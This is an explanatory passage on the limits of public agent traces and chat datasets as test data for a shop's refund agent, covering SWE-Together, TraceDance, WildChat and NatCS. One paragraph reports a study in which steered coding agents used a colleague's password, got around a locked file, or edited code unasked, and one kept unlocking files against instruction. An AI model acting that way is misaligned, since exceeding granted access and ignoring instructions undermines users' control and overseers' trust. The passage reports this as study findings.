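Published traces are rarely ready to run as test cases. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 11,260 public coding sessions and ended with 109 test cases, about 1%. They required each session to have several real user messages, a restorable version of the code, and a result they could check on their own machines. They rejected sessions whose main work depended on private passwords or live services. Most customer-service traces would fail the same filter unless the company also published a copy of its database, because tasks such as refunds depend on live records throughout.

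A message labelled as coming from the user may not have been written by a person. *TraceDance* (2026) examines sessions with OpenClaw, another agent that people use for their own tasks, and reports that people wrote only 30.8% of the messages with that label. The software generated the rest, such as reminders and scheduled prompts. A program that cut conversations at random "user" messages would therefore mostly test replies to software.

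Public traces can still expose differences between agents. Lim and Neo continued 100 SWE-chat sessions in three directions with three models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around a locked file, and Kimi K3 to change code when the user had only asked a question. When explicitly told not to unlock files, Kimi K3 sometimes still did, while the other two stopped completely. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, had reported similar overeagerness. But Lim and Neo had a model steer every session towards one of these temptations, so their rates don't predict how often agents behave this way in ordinary work.

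### What the refund team can borrow

None of these collections contains customers asking a shop's agent for a refund. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, illustrates how hard it is to find suitable data outside programming. The researchers considered two collections in which agents operate screens, but one had no written messages from the agent and the other took too long to process.

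*Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a test of sales agents, relies on real customer dialogues but releases only a small part of them because of rules on customer data. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes two public alternatives, NatCS and Bitext. In NatCS, people act out support calls in retail, travel and banking, imitating the interruptions and confusions of real calls. Bitext's dialogues are synthetic. The shop could use NatCS to make its simulated customers less tidy, but the actors did not have real problems, such as a broken kettle, and people speak differently on the phone from how they type.

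WildChat could help the shop choose a model if the shop looks only for large differences. Suppose model A insults the user in 2 of 100,000 replies and model B in 40. That gap is much wider than WildChat's typical error, so A is probably safer in this respect. If the counts were 20 and 30, the shop should ignore the difference. It should be even more cautious with models from other developers, because OpenAI has checked WildChat only against real use of its own models.

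The team can also use public conversations to test its evaluation process. It can cut off 200 of them after a user's message, have the agent's model reply, and check whether two employees agree with the automatic grader. This would reveal faults in the replay software before the shop has any customers. The team would need to check the grader again later on refund conversations, where grading requires reading tool calls and applying the shop's policy.

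In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. The shop could also write simulated customers who do each of these things, for example one who replies "no, the other kettle". It shouldn't copy the 46% rate, since developers reviewing code object for different reasons than people waiting for a refund.

The shop can't use any of this data to estimate its own mix of requests or failure rate, or to determine the correct answers for its agent. For example, a WildChat user who mentions a refund may want help writing to a shop, in which case the right reply is a letter. The shop's refund agent would have to find the order, apply the 30-day limit and issue the refund.
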